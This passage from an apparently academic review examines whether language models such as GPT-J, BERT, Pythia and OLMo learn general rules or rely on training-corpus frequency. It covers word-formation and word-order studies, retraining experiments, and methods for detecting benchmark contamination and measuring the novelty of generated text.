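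GPT-J seems to rely on token frequency where people rely on type frequency. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. They gave it 200 invented adjectives, such as "friquish", and compared its choices with those of two simpler programs fitted to the Pile. One learns rules, and the other stores examples and chooses by resemblance to them. For regular endings such as *-ish*, both programs matched GPT-J's choices equally well. For the less regular *-ous*, the example-based program matched 70.3% of its choices when it counted tokens, compared with 65.7% for the better version of the rule program. For *-ive*, the difference was smaller (68.8% against 66.2%) and not significant.

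The researchers then tested GPT-J on real words. It preferred the existing noun to the alternative more strongly when the noun occurred over 100 times in the Pile than when it occurred ten times or fewer. This held for all ten endings they studied, including *-less*, which almost always takes *-ness*. The researchers conclude that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of these endings, because a system with a rule would generate regular nouns as needed and would not have to store them.

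That conclusion depends on applying the invariance premise to confidence instead of accuracy, and it is too strong. A model that can derive "selfishness" by rule may also remember the word, and the memory would make it more confident. The result shows that stored words contribute to GPT-J's choices, but not that GPT-J lacks a rule.

Their comparison with 22 English speakers is more informative. The speakers' choices for the invented adjectives were closest to those of the program that relies on resemblance and counts types. GPT-4 chose the form most speakers preferred for only 44% of the adjectives in *-ive* and 40% of those in *-ous*, both below chance. Both models are now old, and the test covers one small area of English. Counting how many different multiplications contain 23, as well as how often 23 occurs, would show whether type frequency matters in arithmetic too.

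### From a gap to a missing rule

Even if a rule did apply equally well to all terms, a gap in accuracy between common and rare terms would not show that the model lacks a rule. The model might use the rule on some questions and recall the answer to others, as people seem to do with large and small sums. Suppose the rule gives the right answer with probability *r* for every number, and the model has also stored a fraction *m* of the products of common numbers. Accuracy is then *r* on rare numbers and *m* + (1 − *m*)*r* on common ones, which leaves a gap of *m*(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.5, accuracy is 60% on rare numbers and 80% on common ones.

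Accuracy on rare terms is a better guide to whether a model has learned a rule than the size of the accuracy gap between frequent and rare terms. By this measure, there is little evidence that GPT-J learned a rule for multiplication, because it got most questions about the least frequent numbers wrong. It was far more accurate overall on addition, so a mixture of rule and recall is more plausible there.

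A model may also need many examples before it learns a rule at all. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, the researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with an artificial task mixed in. The task was either comparing two items by a hidden order or modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Randomly chosen tokens stood for the items, so the models couldn't have seen the tasks elsewhere. The researchers kept half of each task's 10,000 examples for testing. The training examples appeared at rates from about 1,000 per batch of text to one in every ten batches.

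Only the larger models learned the tasks at low frequencies, and they succeeded on the examples held out for testing, so they had learned something general. On modular addition, "grokking", in which a model first memorises its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly, occurred only in larger models that saw the task often.

The researchers explain this by competition for space in the network. In their simplified mathematical version, each feature that would help with a task has a utility

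*u* = π × λ

where π is the task's frequency and λ is how much the feature contributes to solving it. A network with room for *N* features keeps the *N* with the highest utility, so a small network fills up with features for common tasks. Training on common text also overwrites what a small model has learned about a rare task before the next example comes along. When the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but spaced them further apart, the models learned the task less well. A larger model retains more between examples and can build on it. The paper therefore suggests that memorisation can support abstraction, because a model has to hold on to individual cases long enough to find what they have in common.

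A model that fails on a rare task may thus have good rules for common ones. But the experiment varied the frequency of a whole task, while the gap in arithmetic is between different numbers within a single task. Slow learning of multiplication does not by itself explain why a model would multiply 24 correctly but not 23. The researchers also caution that they did not test larger models or more extreme frequencies. Their models could still be used to test the invariance premise directly, since the tokens that stand for the items will differ in how often they occur in ordinary text. If a model that has learned the comparison does worse on the rarer tokens, a learned rule is affected by term frequency.

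### Equal accuracy without a rule

Equal accuracy on common and rare terms doesn't show that a model has learned a rule either. The model may have seen all the terms often enough to store the answers. If it stores a product by the thousandth occurrence, it will do as well on a product that occurs 10,000 times as on one that occurs a million times. A table of answers to all 5,000 multiplication questions is tiny for a network with six billion parameters. Even the rarer numbers in that test occur millions of times in the Pile.

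Merullo and colleagues found thresholds that show a similar levelling off, since extra occurrences made little difference to relations that were already common. GPT-J's conversion of decades to years, where the gap disappeared, is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned to put a zero on the end or may have stored a hundred answers. A flat curve is good evidence of a rule only if the test includes items too rare for the model to have stored.

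### A lookup table and a noisy rule with the same frequency curve

We can conclude little from the curve alone, as a hypothetical example shows. Two models multiply 10, 23 and 24 by numbers from 1 to 50, and *n* is the number of times a given one of these three numbers occurs in the pretraining corpus.

- The lookup table answers only from stored products. Each time 23 occurs, there is a one in two million chance that the model stores its product with a given second number. After *n* occurrences, the chance that it has stored that product is about 1 − *e*^(−*n*/2,000,000).
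- The noisy rule always multiplies correctly, but it may misread the first number. It reads the number correctly with probability 1 − *e*^(−*n*/2,000,000), because practice improves its representation, and otherwise takes it for a neighbour.

| Questions | Lookup table (% correct) | Noisy rule (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Products of 23 (1 million occurrences) | 39 | 39 |
| Products of 24 (2 million occurrences) | 63 | 63 |
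| Products of 10 (8 million occurrences) | 98 | 98 |
| Products of 24 that never occur in the corpus | 0 | 63 |

The lookup table and the noisy rule have the same accuracy on each number, so they have the same performance gap. They differ on unseen combinations. If the corpus contains 24 as often as before but never 24 times 18, the lookup table has nothing to retrieve, while the noisy rule is unaffected. BERT lost only a little accuracy on unseen subjects and verbs, which is much closer to how the noisy rule behaves.

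Some errors can also distinguish a noisy rule from a lookup table. If the noisy rule misreads 24 as 23, it answers 414 to 24 × 18, but a lookup table might give the same answer by confusing neighbouring entries. Similarly, people who answer 56 to 8 × 6 may be confusing stored facts or reading 6 as 7. A misreading should affect other tasks as well, so the model with the noisy rule should sometimes answer 41 to 24 + 18, and a probe should find 23 in its internal activity when it does. There would be no reason to expect either result if the model were confusing stored products.

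A model that relies on many overlapping shortcuts could pass the test of unseen combinations without having the rule for multiplication, but its mistakes should differ from those of a model that has the rule and misreads a number. For 18 × 24, shortcuts based on the answer's rough size or last digit could produce 442 instead of 432. Misreading 24 cannot explain that error, because the rule would still give a multiple of 18, and 442 is not one.

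## Controlling frequency in test items and in training data

To test whether frequency explains a model's accuracy, researchers can control frequency in the test questions or in the training text. Selecting questions by frequency takes little compute and works for any model whose training corpus is available for counting. Changing the training text requires retraining a model, but it shows more directly how frequency affects accuracy.

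### Matching, stratifying and regression

In an invented example, a model answers 80 multiplication problems, half with a frequent first number and half with a rare one. People write small numbers more often than large ones, so 30 of the 40 problems with a frequent first number involve small numbers, compared with 10 of the 40 with a rare one.

| First number | Small-number problems | Large-number problems | All problems |
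|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 27 of 30 correct (90%) | 5 of 10 correct (50%) | 32 of 40 correct (80%) |
| Rare | 9 of 10 correct (90%) | 15 of 30 correct (50%) | 24 of 40 correct (60%) |

Overall, the model is 20 percentage points more accurate on frequent numbers, but there is no gap within each size. The overall gap exists only because the frequent set contains more easy problems.

Stratifying means calculating the gap separately for each size and then averaging:

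adjusted gap = Σ P(*s*) × [Acc(frequent, *s*) − Acc(rare, *s*)]

Here *s* is a size group and P(*s*) is its share of all problems. In the example, the adjusted gap is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.

In matching, the researcher pairs each frequent problem with a rare one of the same size and discards the rest. The example allows ten pairs of small problems and ten pairs of large ones. If the matched problems are typical of their groups, the model gets 14 of the 20 frequent problems right and 14 of the 20 rare ones, but half of the original 80 problems go unused. Lehmann and colleagues balanced their questions similarly by making all sixteen combinations of four factors equally common.

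Regression keeps all the problems and estimates the contribution of each factor from an equation such as

accuracy = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × frequent + *b*₂ × small

where "frequent" and "small" are 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The figures in the table give *b*₀ = 0.5, *b*₁ = 0 and *b*₂ = 0.4. If the researcher leaves size out, *b*₁ becomes 0.2, which is the raw gap. A regression can use the exact size of each number, and it can include several factors at once, as Chan and colleagues did in their comparisons of countries. But the equation has to have the right form. If frequency helped only with large numbers, this one would miss that unless the researcher added a term for the combination.

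All these methods adjust only for what the researcher has measured. Sorting problems into only two size groups is also crude. If "small" covers everything from 2 to 30, the frequent problems in that group will probably involve smaller numbers than the rare ones, so some of the difference in difficulty will remain.

A more basic problem is that some frequent items have no rare counterpart. There are no rare single-digit numbers, so nothing in the GPT-J experiment could be matched with 2 or 3. A regression would still produce an estimate for them, but only by assuming that a trend fitted to other numbers extends to them. Adjustment is therefore much more informative about the gap between numbers like 23 and 24 than about the 77.6-point gap between the most and least frequent numbers.

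### Over-control

If the table had the same figures but its columns were labeled "numbers the model represents well" and "numbers the model represents badly", the gap within each column would still be zero. But frequency might be the reason the model represents some numbers well. In that case, frequency would have caused the whole 20-point gap, and stratifying would have hidden a real effect. The mistake of adjusting for a variable through which the cause acts is called over-control.

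Both versions of the table contain the same figures, so no calculation can show which adjustment is correct. To choose between them, the researcher has to know what causes what. Frequent use in a corpus can improve a model's representation of 7, but it cannot make 7 a small number.

In the BERT experiments by Wei and colleagues, most of the agreement errors on rare verbs came from misclassifying the verb as singular or plural. If an evaluator had compared frequent and rare verbs only where the probe classified both correctly, most of the gap would probably have disappeared, and the evaluator might have decided that frequency didn't matter. That comparison would be over-control if the question were whether frequency affects agreement, but it would be the right one for testing whether BERT applies the rule equally well once it has classified the words.

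It is harder to decide whether to control for tokenisation. Tokenisers usually build their vocabulary from common strings, so a common number is more likely to be a single token. Adjusting for the number of tokens therefore removes one way frequency can affect accuracy. This is reasonable in a test of abstraction, since how a number is split has nothing to do with multiplication, but it would understate the total effect of frequency. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only verbs whose singular and plural forms were each a single token.

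### Items that never occur in the corpus

Another approach is to use items that never appear in the training data, so the model cannot have stored them. These items can be new combinations of familiar parts or invented words.

The BERT experiments compared subject-verb pairs that had occurred together in training (seen pairs) with pairs that had not (unseen pairs). On ordinary Wikipedia sentences, BERT's error rate was 3.3% for seen pairs and 8.8% for unseen pairs. But in ordinary sentences, other words can also indicate the verb form. In "two … and their dogs", for example, "two" shows that the verb is plural, whatever the subject. The researchers therefore also built about 7.5 million meaningless sentences from 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames, in which only the subject shows which verb form is correct. On these sentences, the error rates for seen and unseen pairs differed by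 only two percentage points. Even this difference may overstate how much BERT relies on stored pairs, because unseen pairs tend to consist of rarer words.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applies a similar test to adjective order, such as English speakers' preference for "big red car" over "red big car". Two Pythia models, with 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, reached about 85% accuracy on pairs of adjectives that had not occurred in their training text, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy gap between pairs that never occurred and pairs that occurred once was much bigger for the larger model. These two groups of pairs are nearly matched on frequency, so the bigger gap suggests that the larger model could store something useful from a single occurrence.

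These tests rule out recall of the particular pair, but they do not equalise the frequency of its words, and a common adjective may be easier to place than a rare one.

Using invented words also removes the frequency of the word itself as a confound. Hofmann and colleagues checked that the Pile contained none of their 200 invented adjectives and neither of the two nouns GPT-J could form from each. They used twelve prompts to measure which noun GPT-J assigned the higher probability.

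One of the adjectives was "pepulative". The program that learns rules chose "pepulativity", because *-ity* is the more reliable ending after *-tive*. Counting each different word once would also favour *-ity*, since 88 nouns formed from adjectives in *-lative* end that way and only 27 end in *-ness*. But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, and "manipulativity" only 26 times. GPT-J preferred "pepulativeness", as did the program that stores examples and counts every occurrence. In this one example, the frequency of similar words seems to have affected GPT-J's answer, even though "pepulative" itself had a frequency of zero.

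Both programs match GPT-J equally well on regular endings, so tests with invented words cannot distinguish whether the model applies a rule there or works by analogy, choosing an ending based on resemblance to stored examples. Hofmann and colleagues argue that the same problem affects research on verb agreement, which is also very regular. On this view, BERT might be treating unseen subject-verb pairs like similar pairs it has seen.

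They also found that frequency affected GPT-J's confidence in real words less for endings that nearly always take the same noun form and more for mixed ones. The degree of mixture accounted for 75% of the variation in this effect. The researchers consider this incompatible with rules, but a model with both a rule and stored words would probably show the same pattern.

People's judgments of words depend less on whole-word frequency than GPT-J's do. Hofmann and colleagues separately compared GPT-J's probabilities with existing ratings of how familiar English words seem to people. Among rare words, people found those made of recognisable parts, such as "precancellation", more familiar than words that can't be divided. GPT-J gave the divisible words slightly lower probabilities than the indivisible ones. Across all 19,320 words, frequency accounted for 75% of the variation in GPT-J's probabilities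 but only 37% of the variation in people's ratings. People can therefore use their knowledge of a rare word's parts in a way that GPT-J apparently does not, at least when judging how likely the word is.

A model's overall exposure to a language can matter too. The psychologist Jean Berko introduced the "wug test" in 1958, asking children to form the plural of invented words such as "wug". *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* adapts the test for language models and reports that accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is. Languages with more speakers tend to have more text online, so the training data probably contained more examples of their patterns, even though the test words were new.

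A test with unseen items also needs a baseline, because a model can be right by chance. The toolkit in the *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* uses the 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. Researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on altered answers to 57 of them and test it on the other 24. Under one rule, the altered answer is the sum plus 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and the sum plus 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 equals 26 and 3 + 5 equals 17.

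A second copy of the model receives the same additions with their answers shuffled, so there is no rule to learn. Its accuracy on the 24 unseen additions indicates how often a model would be right just from knowing the range of likely answers. The manual describes the method but gives no results. The method tests what a model learns in fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether the model had already learned to add during pretraining.

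### Corpus counts and general preferences in paired words

"Bread and butter" is much more common than "butter and bread", although both are grammatical. Linguists call such pairs binomials. Some ordering preferences seem to come from hearing one order more often, while others follow general tendencies, such as putting short words before long ones. People rely mainly on experience for common binomials and on the general tendencies for rare ones, so binomials are a useful test of whether models have similar tendencies.

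Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion. They had 594 English binomials, each with a score for the order that the general tendencies favour. For each binomial they calculated how much more probable the model considered the alphabetical order than the reverse, and fitted a regression:

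log odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁Abs + *b*₂Obs + *b*₃Freq + *b*₄(Freq × Abs) + *b*₅(Freq × Obs)

Abs is the score from the general tendencies, and Obs is the share of occurrences that are in alphabetical order. Freq is the logarithm of the total count in both orders, which separates a binomial's overall frequency from its preferred order. The last two terms let the influence of each preference change with frequency.

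In all eight models, the observed order predicted the model's preference, and the effect was stronger for common binomials. The general tendencies had no detectable effect, even for rare pairs such as "alibis and excuses", which a student might have heard once in their life.

The regression adjusts for observed order, which partly results from the general tendencies, since they influence what people write. Adjusting for it isn't over-control, because the researchers were asking whether models have a preference beyond what they have seen for each pair. But the answer therefore depends on pairs for which the general tendencies and the corpus differ.

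The counts came from Google's n-gram collection rather than the models' training text. Errors in the counts would probably make the general tendencies look more important, because the regression would only partly adjust for observed order. Poor counts are therefore unlikely to explain the failure to find an effect of these tendencies, although errors in the scores for the tendencies could have hidden a weak effect.

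A more serious limit, which Houghton and colleagues acknowledge, is that all their binomials probably occurred in the training data. A model might have learned the general tendencies without using them for pairs it has already seen, so their conclusion that models rely exclusively on observed preferences holds only for familiar pairs. They planned to test OLMo models on new binomials, which would address this.

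Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 pairs in each of eight languages. They tested six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and compared each model's preferences with counts from web text. The models usually favoured the more common order, but their preferences were a less reliable guide to how strongly that order dominates. Agreement was closest in Chinese, partly because many Chinese pairs almost always occur in one order, so a model can match the counts just by choosing that order.

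A model that copied its training counts exactly would match the strength of each preference as well as its direction. The mismatch could mean that models do something other than copy, but the web text was not their training data, so differences between the counts in the two may explain it.

The researchers then trained a probe on Qwen3-4B to predict how strongly a pair favors one order, regardless of which word comes first. On pairs it had not been trained on in any language, its predictions had a rank correlation of up to 0.58 with the corpus figures. A version that used only about 12 of the 2,560 numbers in the model's internal representation still reached 0.52.

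This shows that the model has a general signal for how fixed an expression is. It does not show that the model has a general preference, such as putting short words first, that would determine which word comes first. The signal could also reflect how familiar the phrase is overall, since fixed phrases may well be common. The probe did not separate fixedness from familiarity.

They also altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity along the direction the probe had found. Large pushes one way made the model's preferences less extreme. For "men and women", pushes the opposite way also weakened the preference in languages where it was not already nearly certain. If the direction simply represented preference strength, opposite pushes should have opposite effects, so some of the change may be general disruption.

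The results on word order and word forms differ on how far models go beyond corpus counts. BERT and the Pythia models did well on unseen pairs, while Houghton and colleagues found no sign of general preferences in models up to hundreds of times larger. Part of the difference is that Houghton and colleagues tested familiar binomials, so the models could use stored preferences. The patterns also differ in strength, since a singular subject always takes a singular verb but short words come first only some of the time. A model gains little from learning a weak tendency when it can store the pair.

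Haley (2020) found that many BERT models were worse than people at judging whether new words are plural. Houghton and colleagues mention this as another apparent conflict, but it is compatible with the results on verb agreement, because Wei and colleagues tested new combinations of words BERT knew. They found that BERT needed between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn whether a form was singular or plural.

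### Changing one count and retraining

In an existing corpus, a verb form that occurs often also tends to be common relative to its competing form. On the meaningless sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the competing form, and 62.5% when the competing form was at least 16 times as common. Wei and colleagues could not tell from these figures whether the correct form's absolute count or the ratio between the two forms caused the difference in error rates.

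Their retraining experiments with 60 verbs varied a verb's total count and the ratio of its singular to plural forms separately, and both mattered. They kept the two forms equally common while varying the total count. To vary the ratio, they changed the count of the singular form for 30 of the verbs and of the plural form for the other 30, so a general preference for singular or plural verbs could not produce the result.

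This design rules out the possibility that rare verbs are harder for reasons other than their rarity, because the same verbs are rare in one model's training data and common in another's. The training sets differed in size by less than 1%, and BERT filled in missing words almost equally well whether the verbs occurred once (59.91%) or 10,000 times (59.96%). This is an advantage over replacing large numbers of factual documents or evening out mentions of countries, which also change the subject matter.

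But the researchers left all the other verbs in the training data, so their experiment shows how many examples BERT needs to apply agreement to a particular verb, not how many it needs to learn the rule.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether models can learn a rare construction without seeing any examples of it. English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun, but reject "a five beautiful days". A model that handles this construction correctly might have stored the few examples it saw, or learned it from other text. The researchers removed all examples of the construction from the training data, which was about as much text as a person encounters, and found that the models still learned it.

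The models learned the construction partly from related ones, such as "a few days", which also combine "a" with a plural noun. This rules out recall of the construction itself, which is a stronger result than success on new combinations of words in a familiar pattern. It does not show whether the models learned an abstract rule about when a group of things counts as one unit or extended "a few days" to similar phrases by analogy. The models were small and trained on far less text than commercial ones, which makes it more impressive that they learned the construction, but the result gives little indication of what a larger model would do with the same evidence.

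Houghton and colleagues describe a related experiment by Yao and colleagues (2025) on the choice between "give the ball to her" and "give her the ball". Speakers' choices depend partly on each phrase's length and whether it refers to something living. Yao and colleagues altered the training text so that sentences of this type no longer showed those preferences. The models still learned the preferences from other constructions. This makes the lack of general preferences for binomials more surprising, since a tendency to put short phrases first seems to carry over between constructions. Models may use such tendencies mainly when they have no direct evidence, as in this experiment.

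### Ten experiments in one training run

Retraining a large model for each question is expensive, so Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, combined ten experiments in a single training run. They trained an OLMo 2 model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, altering 1.8% of the tokens for the experiments. They made the same changes when training three other models, the largest of which had 2.7 billion parameters.

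Combining experiments works only if they don't affect one another. In formal terms, the result of experiment *i*, written *Y*ᵢ, should have the same distribution whether *i* runs alone or with any set *T* of the others:

*Y*ᵢ({*i*}) ~ *Y*ᵢ({*i*} ∪ *T*)

To test for interactions in advance, the researchers briefly continued training a partly trained model, replacing about 1% of the data with material from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment. The method can detect interactions. For example, training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points. The researchers found no significant interactions among the ten experiments, but the method was unsuitable for one of them, on verbatim memorisation, and short trials could miss effects that build up over a full run. The combined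 run also reproduced results from five earlier publications. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the altered model was nearly as accurate as the original (55.15% against 55.51%).

In one of the experiments, the researchers controlled frequency by adding texts about invented people and things, which could not have appeared elsewhere in the training data. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they would appear next. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. This method is a practical way to find out how much exposure a fact needs. It is less suitable for measuring the effect of frequency, because the program repeats facts more often when the model is slow to learn them, so frequency depends on difficulty.

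In another experiment, artificial mathematics problems replaced 0.09% of the training data. The model became much better at such problems and could solve some that required more steps than any it had trained on. The improvement on these longer problems was small, but recall of particular problems can't explain it. Only models with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve the problems.

One such run could vary the counts of many numbers at once, but Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments on similar abilities may interfere with one another. For example, raising the count of 24 might also improve accuracy on 23. Researchers would need to test for such interference first, and perhaps use separate runs.

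Their experiment on verbatim memorisation also reveals a weakness in any test that treats text as new because its count in the training data is zero. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none of them had appeared in exactly that form in its training data, probably because the data contained very similar text. An evaluator who searched only for exact matches would have classed all of these sequences as new and could have mistaken the completions for generalisation.

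## N-gram controls: overlap, novelty and distributional memorisation

Exact matching misses near copies, but researchers use it widely because it is fast and requires no retraining. Most versions rely on n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. Researchers use them to remove test questions that occur in the training text, to measure how much of a model's output is new, and to compare a model's probabilities with counts from its training text.

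### The overlap check in GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, first tried to delete test questions from the training data. Their program looked for every 13-gram that a test and the training data had in common, and cut it out along with a window of 200 characters around it. A bug left long documents such as books unfiltered, and training the model again would have cost too much. They therefore removed questions from the tests instead:

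1. Convert the text to lower case and strip the punctuation, so that "Day." matches "day".
2. Choose a length n for each test. This is the number of words that only 5% of the test's questions fall below, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 13.
3. Mark a question as "dirty" if any of its n-grams occurs anywhere in the training data, and as "clean" otherwise.
4. Compare the model's score on the clean questions with its score on all of them. A lower clean score suggests that leaked questions inflated the result.

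On most tests the two scores barely differed, although the check flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the tests. Many of these flags were false positives. In DROP, a reading test, 94% of the questions shared text with the training data, but the matching documents contained only the reading passage, not the question or answer.

The result for PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, is harder to interpret. GPT-3 scored 89.9% on the dirty questions and 79.3% on the clean ones. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, had a similar gap, so recall may not be the explanation. Brown and colleagues suspect that questions copied from web pages are easier. Overlap can therefore be confounded with difficulty, just as term frequency can.

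### Paraphrases and single numbers

An overlap check misses a question that occurs in the training data in different words. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The original begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" and the paraphrase "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". In both, Janet eats three eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so the answer is $18. The longest run of words that the two versions share is four ("muffins for her friends"), so a 13-gram check would class the original as clean even if the paraphrase were in the training data.

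Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on paraphrases of whole test sets to see how much a model could gain from text that passes an n-gram overlap check. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. This is an extreme case, since few corpora would contain a paraphrase of every question, but it shows that passing the check does not rule out recall.

A frequency effect passes the check for a different reason. "What is 24 times 18?" has only five words, so the check can at most search for the whole question. The corpus may contain "24 × 18 = 432" hundreds of times, or 24 near 432 in multiplication tables, without producing a match. A smaller n would not help. With n = 1, the check would flag every question, because every number below 100 occurs in a large corpus. The check records only whether a match exists, whereas GPT-J's accuracy varied with how often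 each number occurred.

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 70.8% of the dirty questions correctly and 71.3% of the clean ones, so n-gram overlap with the training data appears to make no difference. But Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on the same test rose steeply with the number of relevant documents in its training data. The results may differ because the models do, but a more likely explanation is that n-gram overlap misses relevant documents, since a document can state where Dante was born without containing the words of a quiz question about it.

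### Reworded test questions in a 2026 corpus

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how many "semantic duplicates" of test problems Olmo 3's training data contains. A semantic duplicate is a training example that would teach a model how to solve a test problem, even if the wording is different. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data from post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and solve problems. They used an embedding model to find the most similar texts and a language model to judge whether each was a duplicate.

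One study found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming competition problems. GPT-3's 13-gram check would have removed 0.10% of the duplicate pairs for MBPP and 6.09% for CodeForces. Combining all the published methods the study tried removed only 0.57% and 10.87%, respectively.

The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Recall of individual answers cannot explain the gain on the half left out of training. The researchers call this "shallow generalization" because accuracy on a related test of detective stories stayed the same.

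That related test is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, barely above the 24% or so expected from guessing. The training examples also included worked reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, which may have taught the model a useful method. Still, the experiment exposes an assumption behind every overlap check, which is that the leaked questions did not also teach the model how to answer the others. If they did, removing them does not leave a fair test of general ability.

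Accuracy on the unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points even when duplicates made up only four in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for natural data. But they found no problems like MuSR's in the data they searched, so the gain indicates what contamination at this rate could do, not how much it raised Olmo 3's actual score.

### Searchable indexes

To count occurrences rather than just detect a match, researchers need an index, because scanning trillions of words for every query would take too long. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built one called WIMBD in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) and applied it to ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. The index lists the documents in which each word occurs, so it is well suited to questions such as how many documents mention both Dante and Florence.

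These counts are fairly accurate. Merullo and colleagues compared WIMBD's co-occurrence counts with counts from the batches of text used to train an OLMo model, and found a correlation of 0.99. WIMBD's counts were slightly too high because many documents are longer than the sequences a model processes. If Dante appears on the first page of a book and Florence on the last, WIMBD counts a co-occurrence even though the two names fall in different training sequences.

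*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) used a different structure, a suffix array, which makes it easy to count phrases of any length. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. All occurrences of "Dante was born in" are therefore next to each other, so a program can count them by finding only the first and the last. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The public version covers Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4, about five trillion tokens in total.

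The same index can predict text. A conventional n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, usually no more than four. Liu and colleagues remove this limit:

*P*(*w* | context) = count(*c* followed by *w*) / count(*c*)

Here *c* is the longest ending of the context that occurs anywhere in the corpus. Suppose the context is "My neighbour insists that Dante was born in". If the whole phrase never occurs, the model drops words from the front until it finds a match. If that match is "Dante was born in", which occurs 40 times and is followed by "Florence" in 36 of them, the model gives "Florence" a probability of 0.9.

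On human-written text, this unbounded n-gram model gave the correct next token a probability above 0.5 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a model limited to 5-grams. Documents that overlapped heavily with the test text had been removed from the corpus. When the unbounded model could match at least the last 15 tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time. A program that only looks up matching text can thus predict nearly half the tokens in a new document, so a language model's success on those tokens is poor evidence of abstraction.

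However, language models probably do more than look up the longest match. On the tokens that Llama 2 models predicted worst, the unbounded model was still right over 20% of the time, so the two succeed on partly different tokens. The unbounded model is also poor at recalling facts. In "Dante, who wrote the Divine Comedy, was born in", the longest match might be only "was born in", which leaves out Dante, the name that determines the answer.

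### Private and synthetic data

An index cannot cover the private corpora of commercial models, and even for more open models the public corpus may only approximate the training data. Elazar and colleagues report that six of their ten corpora differ from the version used to train the corresponding model, including RedPajama, an attempt to reproduce the data for Meta's first LLaMA model. A count of zero in such a corpus does not show that a question was new to the model.

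A further problem is that most developers keep their post-training data private, so outsiders cannot check it for test items. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, in the data the Olmo team had used for reinforcement learning. They could find the copies only because the Olmo team publishes its post-training data. The team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the error.

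Synthetic data, meaning text that one model generates to train another, can contain reworded test questions. Yang and colleagues examined CodeAlpaca, a public collection of programming examples generated by GPT-3.5, and found reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in the HumanEval programming test. An exact search of the collection would miss these. Synthetic data may also make web counts misleading, because a developer can generate thousands of examples of a task that is rare on the web. A model might then do well on an apparently rare task simply because it was trained on many examples of it.

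### How much generated text is new

A researcher can check whether the model's output is new, rather than whether the test is new to the model. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, define n-novelty as the share of n-grams in a text that do not occur in the training corpus. In their example, which uses letters, the corpus contains only "hello" and "world", so "lloyd" has one new letter out of five (*y*), two new pairs out of four (*oy* and *yd*) and two new triples out of three. Longer sequences are more likely to be new whoever writes them, so the researchers needed human text for comparison.

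The researchers first tried the Pile's own validation set, which its creators had kept out of training. But a quarter of its documents shared a 50-token sequence with the training set, and 2.4% occurred there in full. The researchers therefore used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was collected. The table compares these with text from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

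| Length of sequence | New in Pythia's text (%) | New in human text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8 | 5 |
| 10 tokens | 93 | 98 |
| 100 tokens | 99 | 100 |

Pythia combined neighbouring tokens in new ways slightly more often than people did, but it also repeated more long passages. Many of these passages were software licences and standard lines of code. One of them, 64 tokens long, occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

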